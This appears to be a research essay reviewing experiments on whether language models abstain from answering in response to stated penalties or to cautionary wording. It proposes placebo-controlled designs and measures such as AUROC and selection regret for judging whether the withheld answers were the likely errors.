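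GPT-4o's scores on GPQA also fit a threshold rule applied to inflated confidence. With three prompts, it scored −1.12 when the penalty for an error was 4 points and −0.05 when it was 8. An agent with calibrated credences can't expect to score higher under a heavier penalty. GPT-4o's score probably rose because many of its confidence reports lay between the two thresholds, .80 and .89, so it answered those questions under the lighter penalty and refused them under the heavier one.

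Splitting the task also led models to write out expected-value calculations much more often, as judged by GPT-4o-mini. One reply without a calculation put confidence at .95 but argued against answering because the loss of 8 points was too large. At that confidence, answering was worth .95 − .40 = .55 points on average. If the model refused, it did so because of the size of the penalty even though its confidence was above the threshold, which is how general caution would appear in a single case.

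When the second prompt showed the model only the answer letter, without the reasoning, calibration improved, and final scores improved in 10 of 12 comparisons. The reported confidence therefore seems to have influenced the decisions. However, the third prompt included that confidence as a written number. The experiment shows that these models could apply a threshold to a probability written in the prompt, but it doesn't show that they consult a credence of their own when they answer normally.

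### Where abstention rises

Mohamadi and colleagues did find rising abstention on GPQA. GPT-4o abstained on 22 of the 448 questions (4.91 per cent) under the control prompt and on 93 (20.76 per cent) at λ = 100. DeepSeek-Chat went from 7 questions to 49. These increases are too large to be chance, but the control prompt contains no scoring rule and no request to maximise reward, so some of the rise could come from that added text rather than from the size of the penalty.

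Wrong answers also became rarer, as they would have even if the models had dropped answers at random. GPT-4o didn't abstain nearly often enough. It answers about half of GPQA correctly, judging by its scores in Wu and colleagues' experiment, but it still answered 79 per cent of the questions at a threshold of .99.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) tested the most capable models in these experiments for *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the *Nature* article whose scoring rewards abstention instead of penalising errors. In February 2026 they asked Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, all from the second half of 2025, the 4,326 short factual questions in the SimpleQA benchmark. They used thresholds of 0, .5, .75 and .9. With one exception, abstention rose with the threshold. The prompt for a threshold of 0 is worded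 differently and tells the model to guess, so the rise from 0 to .5 could partly reflect wording. From .5 to .9 only the numbers change, so most of the models must have responded to those.

Scores at λ = 1 also suggest that the models abstained selectively. At that penalty, the score is the share of questions answered correctly minus the share answered wrongly. Dropping answers at random would shrink it towards zero, but telling the models about the scoring raised it.

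| Model | Scoring not mentioned | Scoring stated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.18 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

The likely reason is that the models withheld more wrong answers than right ones, though they may also have changed some answers between prompts.

In a separate run with no scoring rule in the prompt, GPT-5-mini gave no answer to 63.2 per cent of the SimpleQA questions, answered 16.0 per cent correctly and got 20.8 per cent wrong. When told that only correct answers earned credit, it declined 1.5 per cent, answered 21.8 per cent correctly and got 76.7 per cent wrong. If its original answers stayed about the same, only about 9 per cent of the additional answers were right, compared with 43 per cent of the original ones. GPT-5-mini therefore appears to have been withholding mostly wrong answers before any penalty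 was mentioned. This comparison removes a reason to abstain rather than adding one, so it doesn't show which answers the model would drop as penalties rise.

The four larger models still answered too often. At thresholds of .75 and .9, where they scored worse than if they had always abstained, their answers were right less than 75 and 90 per cent of the time, respectively. Kalai and colleagues also tried a simple correction: generate two answers, ask the same model whether they agree, and abstain if they don't. At λ = 1, with the scoring stated, this raised GPT-5's score from 0.18 to 0.30. Random abstention can't account for the gain, because it would lower a positive score on average. Disagreement between GPT-5's answers therefore carried information about errors that the model hadn't fully used when deciding whether to abstain.

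This combination of rising abstention, some selectivity and too many answers fits an agent with fixed credences that are too high. It also fits a model that treats a larger penalty as a stronger warning and, when warned, declines the kinds of question that look difficult.

### Why some results are flat and others rise

| Study | Models date from | Questions | Prompt states | Abstention at higher stakes |
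|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | 2024 to January 2025 | GPQA, for refusal rates | Points | Far too low, even when a correct answer earned nothing |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 2024 to mid-2025 | GSM8K, MedQA | Points | Flat, near zero |
| Mohamadi and colleagues | 2024 to mid-2025 | GPQA | Points | Rises in several models |
| Wang and colleagues | April to December 2025 | HLE, GPQA, GSM8K | Points | Nearly flat |
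| Kalai and colleagues | July to November 2025 | SimpleQA | Threshold and credit for abstaining | Rises, with one exception |

The age of the models doesn't explain the difference, since Wang and colleagues tested models about as recent as those of Kalai and colleagues. GPT-5-mini appears in both studies. It declined most SimpleQA questions when no penalty was stated, but under RiskEval's prompt it kept answering HLE and GPQA questions at penalties of 10 and above. For that model, the difference must come from the questions or the prompts. Model size may also matter, since Wang and colleagues tested mostly small or fast versions, while Kalai and colleagues' main experiment used flagship models.

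SimpleQA asks for isolated facts, which a model either recalls or doesn't. GPQA, HLE and GSM8K often require reasoning, and a model that has reasoned its way to an answer may be less likely to withhold it. Mohamadi and colleagues suggest that harder tasks make uncertainty more visible, which would explain why abstention rose on GPQA and not on GSM8K. But difficulty can't be the only factor, because HLE is harder than GPQA and RiskEval's results were nearly flat on both.

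The prompts differ in how much they leave the model to work out. Kalai and colleagues tell the model the probability below which it should abstain. In the other three studies, the model has to convert points into a threshold, estimate its chance of being right and compare the two while answering. Wu and colleagues' results suggest that models often fail to combine these steps, though they can do them separately. Whether the prompt describes rewards or penalties probably matters less, since Kalai and colleagues got similar results in a small check that used penalties instead. A direct test would give the same models the same questions, once with only the points and once with the threshold stated, but none of the four studies did this.

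The studies also differ in how a model has to abstain, which may be by writing "ABSTAIN", choosing a listed option or replying "N". Moon's results suggest that merely naming the reply can change how often a model uses it.

All of these models date from 2025 or earlier. GPT-5-mini's behaviour changed so much with the question and the prompt that neither the flat nor the rising results can be assumed to hold for newer models.

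## Experiments that change the cautionary wording and keep the stakes fixed

A sentence about penalties usually adds a number and a warning about mistakes to a prompt, and it is often the first hint that the model may decline to answer. If abstention then rises, any of the three could be responsible. To test whether the size of the penalty is the cause, an experiment needs a control prompt that resembles the penalty prompt in every other way, much as a drug trial uses a placebo.

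### What a placebo prompt has to match

A full version of the experiment needs four kinds of prompt:

- no rule: the question alone
- caution only: for example, "mistakes are serious here, so take care"
- scoring only: a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 3, and "I don't know" earns 0
- caution and scoring together

The prompts that contain scoring should come in several versions with different penalties.

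Suppose two models each answer eight of ten questions when there is no rule. One is the fixed-credence agent with the ten credences used earlier. It acts as though the penalty were 1 when the prompt doesn't mention one, and 3 when the prompt warns that mistakes are serious. The other halves the number of questions it answers for each warning in the prompt, and it treats any mention of a penalty as a warning.

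| Questions answered | No rule | Caution only | Scoring only, λ = 1, 3, 9 | Caution and scoring, λ = 1, 3, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-credence agent | 8 | 4 | 8, 4, 2 | 8, 4, 2 |
| Model that counts warnings | 8 | 4 | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 2 |

When a prompt adds a warning without stating the scoring, a model that acts on its credences behaves the same as one that just follows the warning, because the first has to estimate the penalty for a mistake and the warning may raise its estimate. Once the prompt states the scoring, an added warning shouldn't change the first model's answers. Adding a warning to a stated penalty is therefore a better test than adding one to a bare question. Even then, the first model might infer from the warning that the questions are tricky and lower its credences.

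The placebo also has to match the penalty prompt in length, tone and any mention of abstaining. If only the penalty prompt names "I don't know" as a reply, a rise in abstention may come from those words. The closest match for a penalty sentence is the same sentence with a zero, "a wrong answer loses 0 points", under which an agent trying to maximize its score should answer every question. Wu and colleagues included a zero-penalty setting, and their models still refused some questions. Another useful control mentions a penalty that applies to a different quiz, so the prompt contains the number but the number is irrelevant.

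In the log-odds formula used earlier, a warning lowers α, and the size of the penalty acts through γ. Comparing a cautionary prompt with one that has no rule estimates the change in α, and varying the penalty while keeping the wording fixed estimates γ. Neither comparison shows which answers the model drops, so the experiment also needs the answers the model withheld.

### Naming the reply and raising the threshold

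Moon ran the experiment closest to this design. The 12 main models are three published training stages each of OLMo 3 7B, OLMo 2 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. Moon gave each model 500 short factual questions, half from TriviaQA and half from PopQA, in eight versions. One version had no rule, and three stated a threshold of .5, .75 or .9 in the abstention-reward wording of Kalai and colleagues' *Nature* article. The other four were the same but added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows the average percentage of questions on which the 12 models abstained.

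| | No rule | t = .5 | t = .75 | t = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the abstention line | 4 | 24 | 20 | 19 |
| With the abstention line | 54 | 93 | 91 | 92 |

At a threshold of .75, adding a line that named abstaining as a reply raised abstention from 20 to 91 per cent. With that line in place, raising the threshold from .5 to .9 changed abstention by −0.8 points (95 per cent interval −1.2 to −0.4), and the change in individual models ranged from −5.8 to +2.4 points. Before collecting these data, Moon had written down a test of whether abstention would rise with the threshold when the prompt included the line, and the results didn't support such a rise.

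Moon's calculation with recalibrated P(True) gives a rough idea of how much abstention should have changed. Answering only when that estimate exceeded the threshold would have meant declining 54 per cent of the same questions at .5, 83 per cent at .75 and 96 per cent at .9.

The models reacted to the presence of a rule but hardly to the number in it. Stating a threshold of .5 raised abstention from 4 to 24 per cent without the cautionary line, and from 54 to 93 per cent with it. The rule and the line seem to have increased abstention independently. The rule alone multiplied the odds of abstaining by about 7.6, and the line alone by about 28. If the effects simply multiply, the two together should produce about 90 per cent abstention, close to the 93 per cent that Moon observed. This check is rough because it uses averages over 12 models, but the result fits what one would expect if each text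 lowered α.

The line shouldn't have mattered to a fixed-credence agent. Under the rule, the model should already abstain when its probability of being correct is too low, and the line adds nothing about the stakes. The line also stops the model from explaining itself, and a model that can't reason in its reply might be less sure of its answer. But when Moon tried a line that only asked for a short reply, abstention fell from 20 to 9 per cent, so brevity doesn't seem to have made the models abstain.

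The line also changed what an abstention looked like. Without it, Moon's grader, another language model, judged 7.7 per cent of replies at .75 to be no real attempt, although their first sentence didn't decline the question. If we count only replies that decline in the first sentence, abstention rises from about 14 per cent without the line to about 91 per cent with it. The grader slightly affects the size of the line's effect but not its direction.

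### Room to rise, and reversals

Moon's data give two good reasons to doubt that the models failed to respond to the threshold because they had no room to abstain more. With the abstention line, they already declined 93 per cent of questions at a threshold of .5. But without the line they had plenty of room, and abstention fell by 5.5 points as the threshold rose from .5 to .9. Moon also tested eight other open models with up to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and with the line in place four of them abstained far less often than the first models. The table gives their abstention in per cent.

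| With the abstention line | No rule | t = .5 | t = .75 | t = .9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 42 | 63 | 66 | 66 |
| Mistral 7B | 30 | 50 | 49 | 50 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 18 | 38 | 40 | 41 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 32 | 39 | 41 | 39 |

Abstention rose by at most 3.4 points in these models. The largest rise among all eight was 4.8 points, in Qwen2.5-7B.

Credences below .5 on nearly every question would explain why the 12 main models declined 93 per cent of the time with the cautionary line, but not why they declined only 24 per cent of the time without it at the same threshold. Someone defending the credence explanation would have to say that the wording changed the models' credences.

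The fall of 5.5 points means that reversals outnumbered drops by 5.5 per cent of all questions, which we wouldn't expect from noise or from a penalty response. Stakes-dependent credences can't explain the result either, unless the models became more confident as the stakes rose.

Moon looked for reversals over five thresholds, from .5 to .99, on 1,000 questions. On average, a model's decisions broke nesting on 13.5 per cent of the questions. The rate was 30 to 40 per cent for the three versions of OLMo 3 and 1.4 to 8.6 per cent for the other nine models, most of which abstained so rarely that few reversals were possible. The final version of Tulu 3 declined to answer about 5 per cent of questions at a threshold of .75, yet its decisions broke nesting on 8.2 per cent, which suggests that many of its abstentions became answers when the threshold changed.

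With the abstention line, reversals affected only 0.2 to 7.6 per cent of questions. These low rates are weak evidence of better consistency, because Moon used three thresholds there instead of five, and a model that declines almost every question has few chances to reverse itself.

These results may not apply to the strongest models. Moon gave the final versions of the four main models 200 questions from SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned-up SimpleQA, in the wording that Kalai and colleagues had used for the frontier models they tested. Between thresholds of .75 and .9, abstention changed by −3.0 to +1.5 points, so none of the four showed a clear rise. Most of the frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose. The two sets of models differ in size, training and date, so we can't tell from this comparison what makes a model respond to the threshold.

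### Which words raise abstention

Moon also kept the threshold at .75 and changed how the prompt expressed it. None of these prompts included the abstention line.

| Wording | Abstention (%) |
|---|---|
| Original rule, preceded by a request for a short reply | 9 |
| Answer only if more than 75% sure, otherwise abstain | 10 |
| Original rule | 20 |
| Wrong answers lose 3 points, correct ones earn 1, "I don't know" earns 0 | 24 |
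| Reply "I don't know" below 75%, with the reward for each outcome | 35 |
| No threshold: say "I don't know" if you don't know the answer | 55 |

The five versions with a threshold call for the same decisions, but abstention ranged from 9 to 35 per cent, a spread several times larger than the change from raising the threshold. The version without any number produced the most abstention, 55 per cent, about as much as the abstention line without a rule (54 per cent). When forced to answer, the models were wrong on about 53 per cent of these questions. Abstaining on 55 per cent would therefore be close to ideal if they had declined exactly the ones they would get wrong, but the total doesn't show whether they did.

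The points version also names the reply "I don't know" but produced only 24 per cent abstention, so naming the reply doesn't explain the whole pattern. Telling the model to use the reply may matter more than telling it what the reply earns. The last version tells the model to decline what it doesn't know, which isn't a warning, and an agent could reasonably follow that instruction by checking its credences against a cut-off of its own.

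Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, went further and offered replies whose names had nothing to do with uncertainty. They began with 1,000 true-or-false questions from two logic benchmarks, FLD and FOLIO, in which a model decides whether a conclusion follows from some statements. When they added "Unknown" as an option, without mentioning any penalty in the prompt, three models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite) chose it 34.5 per cent of the time on average, and accuracy fell by 19.8 points.

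When "Unknown" was replaced with "Triangular" or "Cerulean", the models chose the new word almost as often, and abstention changed by at most 6.2 points. One model wrote that it couldn't determine the answer and would use "Cerulean" as a placeholder for uncertainty. So an unexplained extra option can raise abstention, and a placebo must offer the same reply options as the penalty prompt. The effect was weak on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where the models chose "Unknown" at most 7.4 per cent of the time.

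When Ling and colleagues removed the extra option and asked the declined questions again, the models were right about 66 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent for guessing. They conclude that the abstentions reflect a bias rather than an inability to answer. That seems correct but incomplete. The models had been right on about 79 per cent of all the questions before the option appeared, so the declined ones were harder for them than average. They were right on about 91 per cent of the questions they still answered. The extra option seems to have determined how many questions the models declined, while something related to difficulty influenced which ones.

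The logic questions also complicate the result. FLD and FOLIO include items whose correct label is "Unknown" because the statements neither prove nor refute the conclusion, although the main experiment left those items out. A model familiar with such tests could take the third option to mean "the statements don't settle it" rather than "I am uncertain". When asked why they had abstained, the models attributed this to the question in 94.6 to 100 per cent of cases, which is also what a model that had misread the option this way would say.

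### Norms, payoffs and harsher warnings

Text about honesty comes closer to a pure caution cue, because it adds no payoff or extra reply option. *I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes such text in a prompt that also asks for the model's confidence and sets payoffs. The text lists five norms, which call for truthfulness, humility, evidence for assumptions, responsibility for one's words, and clarity, and don't mention scores or abstaining.

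The main version of the prompt gives 1 point for a correct answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for "I don't know". Because abstaining now earns something, answering pays only when

p − (1 − p) > 0.4, which means p > 0.7.

Zong and colleagues compared this prompt with one that only told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. After each abstention, they asked for a best guess so they could grade the withheld answers. The table gives GPT-5 mini's results on PopQA. The last two columns are calculated from the rates they report. The scores use the payoffs above for every prompt, including those that didn't mention them.

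| Prompt | Coverage | Accuracy of given answers | Accuracy of withheld answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | .97 | .47 | – | −0.05 |
| "I don't know" if uncertain | .29 | .78 | .36 | 0.45 |
| Confidence, payoffs and norms | .56 | .65 | .20 | 0.34 |

Always abstaining would score 0.40. Responses to the full prompt scored less than that under the payoffs it announced, and the answers given were correct less often than the .70 threshold requires. Responses to the simple instruction, which stated no stakes, would have scored higher under the same payoffs.

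The simple instruction also produced clear selectivity, with accuracy of .78 for the answers given and .36 for those withheld. A model can therefore withhold mostly wrong answers without any penalty, so selectivity under a stated penalty is not evidence that the penalty caused it.

The same instruction had very different effects on other models. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite still answered 70 per cent of the questions, while Meta's Llama 3 8B answered 0.2 per cent. Zong and colleagues prefer their fuller prompt partly because of this unpredictability. On average, that prompt separated right from wrong answers better than other methods at the same coverage, but on GPT-5 mini, ranking answers by the model's stated confidence did slightly better.

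Zong and colleagues conclude from tests that removed components or changed the payoffs that the reward for abstaining had the strongest effect. Asking for confidence kept the models from abstaining indiscriminately, and the norms further concentrated abstention on likely errors. If so, norms without a number can make abstention more selective, which a general push towards caution would not do. This result would fit a model that interprets the norms as a request to rely more on its credences, but it would also fit one that has learned to associate such language with declining hard questions.

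Moon interprets the same results as showing that whether abstaining earns anything matters more than how much it earns. Strong sensitivity to the reward for abstaining can be rational. Raising that reward from 0.4 to 0.5 moves the confidence threshold for answering from .70 to .75, while raising the penalty from 1 to 1.1 moves it only to about .71. The credence explanation therefore also predicts a larger response to the reward than to the penalty, so a test of it has to compare changes that move the threshold by the same amount.

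A harsher warning can also raise abstention a great deal. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Madhusudhan, Yadav and Lacoste, 2026) tested models on image-based questions, about half of them altered to be unanswerable. The standard prompt let models abstain but did not press them to, while the "extreme abstain" prompt added explicit consequences for wrong answers. The table gives results in per cent for 553 science and engineering questions.

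| Model | Abstention, standard → extreme | Unanswerable questions declined | Accuracy on answerable questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.5 → 21.6 | 1.2 → 41.7 | 60.7 → 59.7 |
| GPT-5 | 3.0 → 23.0 | 4.9 → 37.2 | 68.3 → 61.8 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2.2 → 9.4 | 4.0 → 18.2 | 50.0 → 47.3 |

The warning made all three models abstain more, mostly on the questions that had no answer. With the warning, Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy on the answerable questions fell by only one point. The model would have given many fewer correct answers if the warning had simply made it reluctant to answer. But noticing that part of an image is missing is easier than judging whether one's own answer is right, so models may not be this selective on ordinary questions.

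The extreme prompt doesn't isolate the effect of cautionary wording, because it also mentions consequences, and an agent with fixed credences should respond to those. It had much less effect when a second copy of the model checked each answer and could replace it with "I don't know". With this check, Claude Sonnet 4.5 abstained on 65.0 per cent of questions under the standard prompt and 68.5 per cent under the extreme prompt.

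### Changing the instruction and the penalty separately

In *Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA*, Kim and Jung (2026) varied the instruction and the penalty in separate comparisons on the same questions. They took 1,118 ten-option maths questions and deleted the correct option from each, so that "ABSTAIN" was always the best reply. The prompt still offered 4 points for a correct answer, to avoid revealing that there wasn't one. Wrong answers lost 0.5, 1 or 2 points.

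Kim and Jung also compared three instructions, with the penalty fixed at 1. The first told the model that it could abstain and that it should maximise its expected score. The second told it to abstain if unsure, and the third ("none correct") told it to abstain if none of the options was correct. The table shows the percentage of abstentions, averaged over three runs. The two penalty columns use the "none correct" instruction.

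| Model | Penalty 0.5 | Penalty 2 | Maximise score | Abstain if unsure | Abstain if none correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 85.5 | 85.1 | 75.2 | 76.8 | 85.6 |
| GPT-5-nano | 81.4 | 81.8 | 73.4 | 76.1 | 81.1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 69.2 | 70.2 | 55.8 | 48.9 | 69.0 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 46.8 | 47.8 | 20.4 | 29.5 | 47.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.2 | 89.6 | 67.9 | 66.5 | 90.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 83.7 | 85.2 | 75.7 | 74.6 | 83.8 |

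Quadrupling the penalty changed abstention by at most 1.5 points, while the "none correct" instruction raised it by 8 to 27 points compared with the instruction to maximise the score. At first sight, the models again seem to be following the wording and ignoring the size of the penalty.

However, a model that acts on its credences should rarely choose differently under the three penalties. With 4 points for a correct answer, they imply credence thresholds for answering of only .11, .20 and .33. If the model has solved the problem and its answer isn't listed, it should have a credence near 0 in every option and abstain at all three penalties. If it has made a mistake and its wrong answer is listed, it will probably be confident and answer at all three. The choice would depend on the penalty only for credences between .11 and .33, which maths questions probably don't produce often.

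Besides urging caution, the "none correct" instruction tells the model that the list may not contain the answer, which a multiple-choice test normally rules out. An agent that assumes one of the nine remaining options is right has a credence of at least 1/9 in its favourite, and 1/9 is the threshold for answering when a wrong answer loses 0.5 points. It therefore has no reason to abstain at that penalty unless it doubts the list. The instruction can raise abstention by changing the agent's credences, without making it more cautious.

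The "abstain if unsure" line is a better stand-in for a caution cue. Compared with the instruction to maximise the score, it changed abstention by an average of +0.7 points, with a range from −6.9 (GPT-4.1-mini) to +9.1 (GPT-4.1-nano). An agent with fixed credences that knows the scoring should ignore such a line, and the average fits that prediction. The individual models fit it less well, because the two largest changes are many times the variation between runs. Those two changes also go in opposite directions, which is evidence against a simple rule that more cautious words produce more abstention.

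Some of the wrong choices don't seem to fit either explanation. GPT-5-mini correctly worked out that the sum of a series was about 1.582, found no such option, and picked 1.618 as the closest. It seems to have assumed that the test contained a small error and that its author wanted an answer anyway. It must have had very low credence that the sum was 1.618, but it may have been confident that the test would accept that answer.

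Newer models also answer some questions that have no correct option. Claude Sonnet 5 was right on 96.7 per cent of the original questions but abstained on only 79.3 per cent after the correct option was removed. Kim and Jung tested it with a single penalty and a single instruction, so the result can't show whether the model was responding to the penalty or the instruction.

### The experiment that is still missing

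None of these five studies crosses a matched placebo with the size of the penalty and also grades the withheld answers. Moon includes thresholds and the models' forced answers, and compares the abstentions with P(True), but the abstention line changes the form of the reply and isn't a warning. Zong and colleagues include a text without stakes, a range of payoffs and graded guesses, but their norms don't match the payoff text because only the payoff text tells the model what it gains by abstaining. Kim and Jung's questions have no correct answers, so withheld answers can't be graded.

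The missing experiment could use about 500 short factual questions and ten prompts. Two prompts would have no scoring, one with a warning and one without. The other eight would state penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9, each with and without the same warning. Every prompt would offer "I don't know" in the same words, and prompts without the warning would have a neutral sentence of equal length in its place. In a separate conversation, the researchers would tell the model never to abstain, then grade its answers. They would also repeat one prompt with a trivial change, such as an extra line break, to see how many decisions reverse when nothing meaningful has changed.

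Five hundred questions would be enough to detect a modest response to the penalty. Suppose that raising the penalty makes a model stop answering 10 per cent of the questions and start answering another 5 per cent. With N questions, the difference between the two counts is 0.05N, and its standard error is about √(0.15N). For the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, it must be about 2.8 standard errors, which takes roughly 470 questions.

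The two explanations predict different results for these prompts. An agent with fixed credences that tries to maximize its expected points should answer everything at a penalty of 0, answer fewer questions as the penalty rises, and give the same replies with and without the warning. A model that responds only to caution should abstain more whenever the warning is present, and about equally at every penalty, including 0. If a model's behavior falls between these predictions, researchers could compare its answers under the warning alone, with no scoring, to its answers under the penalty at which it answers the most similar number of questions. If it abstains on mostly the same questions in both cases, the warning and the penalty are probably acting on the same ranking of its answers.

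## Measuring whether the dropped answers were the likely errors

A count of abstentions doesn't show what the model would have said, so researchers ask it each question twice, in separate conversations. One prompt forbids abstaining and asks for a best guess. The other states the penalty and allows "I don't know". The researchers grade every forced answer and then check which ones were for questions the model declined when it was allowed to.

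### Counts and error rates

Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right when it has to answer all of them. At a penalty of 1 it declines 20, and at a penalty of 3 it declines the same 20 plus another 30.

| Forced answers | Right | Wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 | 60 | 40 | .60 |
| Dropped at λ = 1 | 6 | 14 | .30 |
| Given at λ = 1, dropped at λ = 3 | 16 | 14 | .53 |
| Given at λ = 3 | 38 | 12 | .76 |

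The simplest estimator of selectivity compares the error rate among the dropped answers with the base error rate, the error rate over all the forced answers. At λ = 3 the model has dropped 50 answers, of which 28 were wrong, an error rate of .56 against a base rate of .40. If it had dropped 50 answers at random, about 20 would have been wrong, give or take 5, so this model is selective.

When the penalty rises from 1 to 3, a calibrated agent with fixed credences should be right on .5 to .75 of the answers it drops. This model was right on .53 of the answers it dropped, but there were only 30, so its true accuracy on such answers could be anywhere from about .35 to .71.

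How often a model is right when it chooses to answer doesn't show whether it dropped its likely errors, so the forced answers are needed too. In the example, that figure rises from .60 to .68 to .76, but a second model that gets 76 of the 100 questions right when forced and then drops 50 at random also ends up at about .76. A model can also raise the figure just by answering less. In the test by Zong and colleagues, GPT-5 mini's answers were right more often under the simple "I don't know" instruction than under the fuller prompt with payoffs and norms, but it gave only about half as many. The answers it withheld were more often wrong under the fuller prompt (80 per cent, against 64).

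The error rate among dropped answers has the opposite weakness. If the model in the example kept only five answers, all correct, 40 of the 95 it dropped would be wrong. That rate of .42 is barely above the base rate, even though the model couldn't have chosen five better answers to keep.

### AUROC and matched coverage

AUROC combines the two sides. For abstentions, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer was dropped and a randomly chosen right one kept, with a pair counting as half when the model dropped both or kept both. This works out as

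AUROC = ½ × (1 + share of wrong answers dropped − share of right answers dropped).

At λ = 3 the model drops 28 of 40 wrong answers (.70) and 22 of 60 right ones (.37), which gives an AUROC of .67. The two penalties together sort the answers into three levels of apparent confidence (dropped at λ = 1, dropped only at λ = 3, never dropped), and the AUROC over those levels is .70.

An AUROC from a single penalty still depends on how many answers the model drops. At λ = 1, the same model scores only .63. A model that dropped just five answers would score .56, even though all five were wrong. Two such AUROCs are therefore hard to compare unless the models answer about the same number of questions.

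Matching the coverage removes that problem. The researcher ranks the forced answers by another measure of confidence, such as P(True), and drops as many of the lowest-ranked ones as the model dropped. Selection regret is the number of right answers the model dropped minus the number the ranking would have dropped, all divided by the number of drops. Suppose the 50 answers with the lowest P(True) include 18 right ones. The model's own 50 drops included 22, so its regret is (22 − 18)/50 = +.08. Random dropping would have removed about 30 right answers, and a perfect choice would have removed only 10.

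Regret is also easy to convert into points. Since coverage is equal, each extra right answer the model drops means it gives an extra wrong one, which lowers its score by 1 + λ points. At λ = 3, four of these swaps lower the score by 16 points over the 100 questions. The model scores 38 − 3 × 12 = 2, and the policy based on P(True) scores 42 − 3 × 8 = 18.

A negative regret means the model chose better than it would have by following the signal. That can happen because the model decides well or because the signal is poor, so the regret should be reported with the signal's AUROC.

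### People who may withhold answers

Psychologists worked out most of this method in studies of human memory. In Koriat and Goldsmith's model, a person retrieves a best candidate answer, and a monitoring process estimates the probability that it is correct. A control process then compares that probability with a response criterion, the counterpart of the threshold t, to decide whether to give the answer. A person can therefore fail by monitoring poorly, by ignoring the resulting estimate, or by setting the criterion badly for the payoffs.

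In their first experiment, 71 students took a 60-question general-knowledge test twice, with either open questions or five options per question. The first time, they had to answer everything and rate their confidence. The second time, they could skip questions. A right answer earned one shekel, and a wrong answer lost one shekel for some students and ten for others. The table gives the average percentage of given answers that were right.

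| | Forced to answer | Error costs 1 | Error costs 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 47 | 76 | 88 |
| Five options | 64 | 84 | 91 |

Koriat and Goldsmith estimated each student's criterion by finding the cut-off in stated confidence that best reproduced which answers the student gave and withheld. The average cut-off was .61 when an error cost as much as a right answer earned, and .84 when it cost ten times as much. The formula's thresholds for those payoffs are .50 and .91, so the students responded to the penalty, but by less than the formula requires. They also knew they wouldn't have to pay if they ended up with a loss, which made the heavy penalty a weaker deterrent. A simple cut-off reproduced 92 per cent of their decisions. Average confidence was .89 for the answers they gave and .29 for those they withheld.

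The second experiment is the more useful one for interpreting language models. It mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which many people confidently say is Sydney. The option to skip raised accuracy from 28 to 75 per cent on the ordinary questions, but only from 12 to 21 per cent on the deceptive ones. The students followed their confidence on both. The rank correlation between confidence and giving an answer was .95 on the ordinary questions and .88 on the deceptive ones, and the estimated criteria were similar, at .68 and .63. But the rank correlation between confidence and being right was .90 on the ordinary questions and only .26 on the deceptive ones. A researcher who had only the graded answers would have seen weak selectivity on the deceptive questions and might have wrongly concluded that the students were ignoring their credences.

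Exams that deduct marks for errors raise the same issue. Many set the deduction so that blind guessing gains nothing on average. With five options and a quarter-point penalty, a random guess is worth .2 − .8 × .25 = 0. This reasoning assumes that candidates either know an answer or guess blindly. In *No Special K!*, Higham tested that assumption by collecting confidence ratings on SAT questions, and found that a model with graded confidence fitted performance better.

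Higham's model, which comes from signal detection theory, assumes that confidence in right answers and confidence in wrong answers follow bell curves of the same width. The distance between the centers of the curves, in standard deviations, is d′. To calculate it, one finds the share of right answers that were given rather than withheld, and the same share for wrong answers. One then converts each share into a position on a standard bell curve and subtracts the second position from the first.

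For the invented model with 100 questions, d′ is .90 at λ = 1, where it gives 54 of its 60 right answers and 26 of its 40 wrong ones. At λ = 3, it gives 38 of the right answers and 12 of the wrong ones, and d′ is .87. The cut-off moves by nearly a full standard deviation, but the model separates right from wrong answers about equally well at both penalties. The single-penalty AUROC rises from .63 to .67 between the two, which could easily be mistaken for better selection.

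This correction assumes that confidence follows bell curves, which may not be true of language models even though it was true of SAT candidates. Koriat and Goldsmith proposed a method that avoids this assumption, the quantity–accuracy profile. It uses the forced answers and their confidence ratings to calculate, for every possible criterion, how many right answers a person would give and how accurate the report would be. Goldsmith's *Quantity-Accuracy Profiles or Type-2 Signal Detection Measures* (2011), a reply to a chapter by Higham, presents the profile and type-2 signal detection as similar methods with a common goal. Maniscalco and Lau's *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data* describes a related statistic, meta-d′, which measures how well confidence ratings track accuracy without being affected by a general bias in responding.

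### Small models against their own confidence signals

Moon applied selection regret to the 12 small open models whose behavior hardly changed with the number in the stated threshold. The comparison used 1,000 questions in the wording without the "I abstain" line, at thresholds from .5 to .99. Moon included a threshold only if the model declined at least 20 questions and answered at least 20.

Besides P(True), Moon used P(IK), short for "I know". This is the probability that the model says "yes" when asked in a fresh chat, before giving any answer, whether it knows the answer to the question. P(IK) is arguably the fairer comparison, because P(True) has the model judge a finished answer, and a model that declines straight away can't have done that.

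The average regret against P(True) was +0.068 (95 per cent interval 0.012 to 0.122). For every 100 questions a model declined, it gave up about seven more right answers than if it had used P(True) to choose which to decline. The average regret against P(IK) was −0.059 (interval −0.119 to 0.005), so the models did no worse than that signal and perhaps slightly better.

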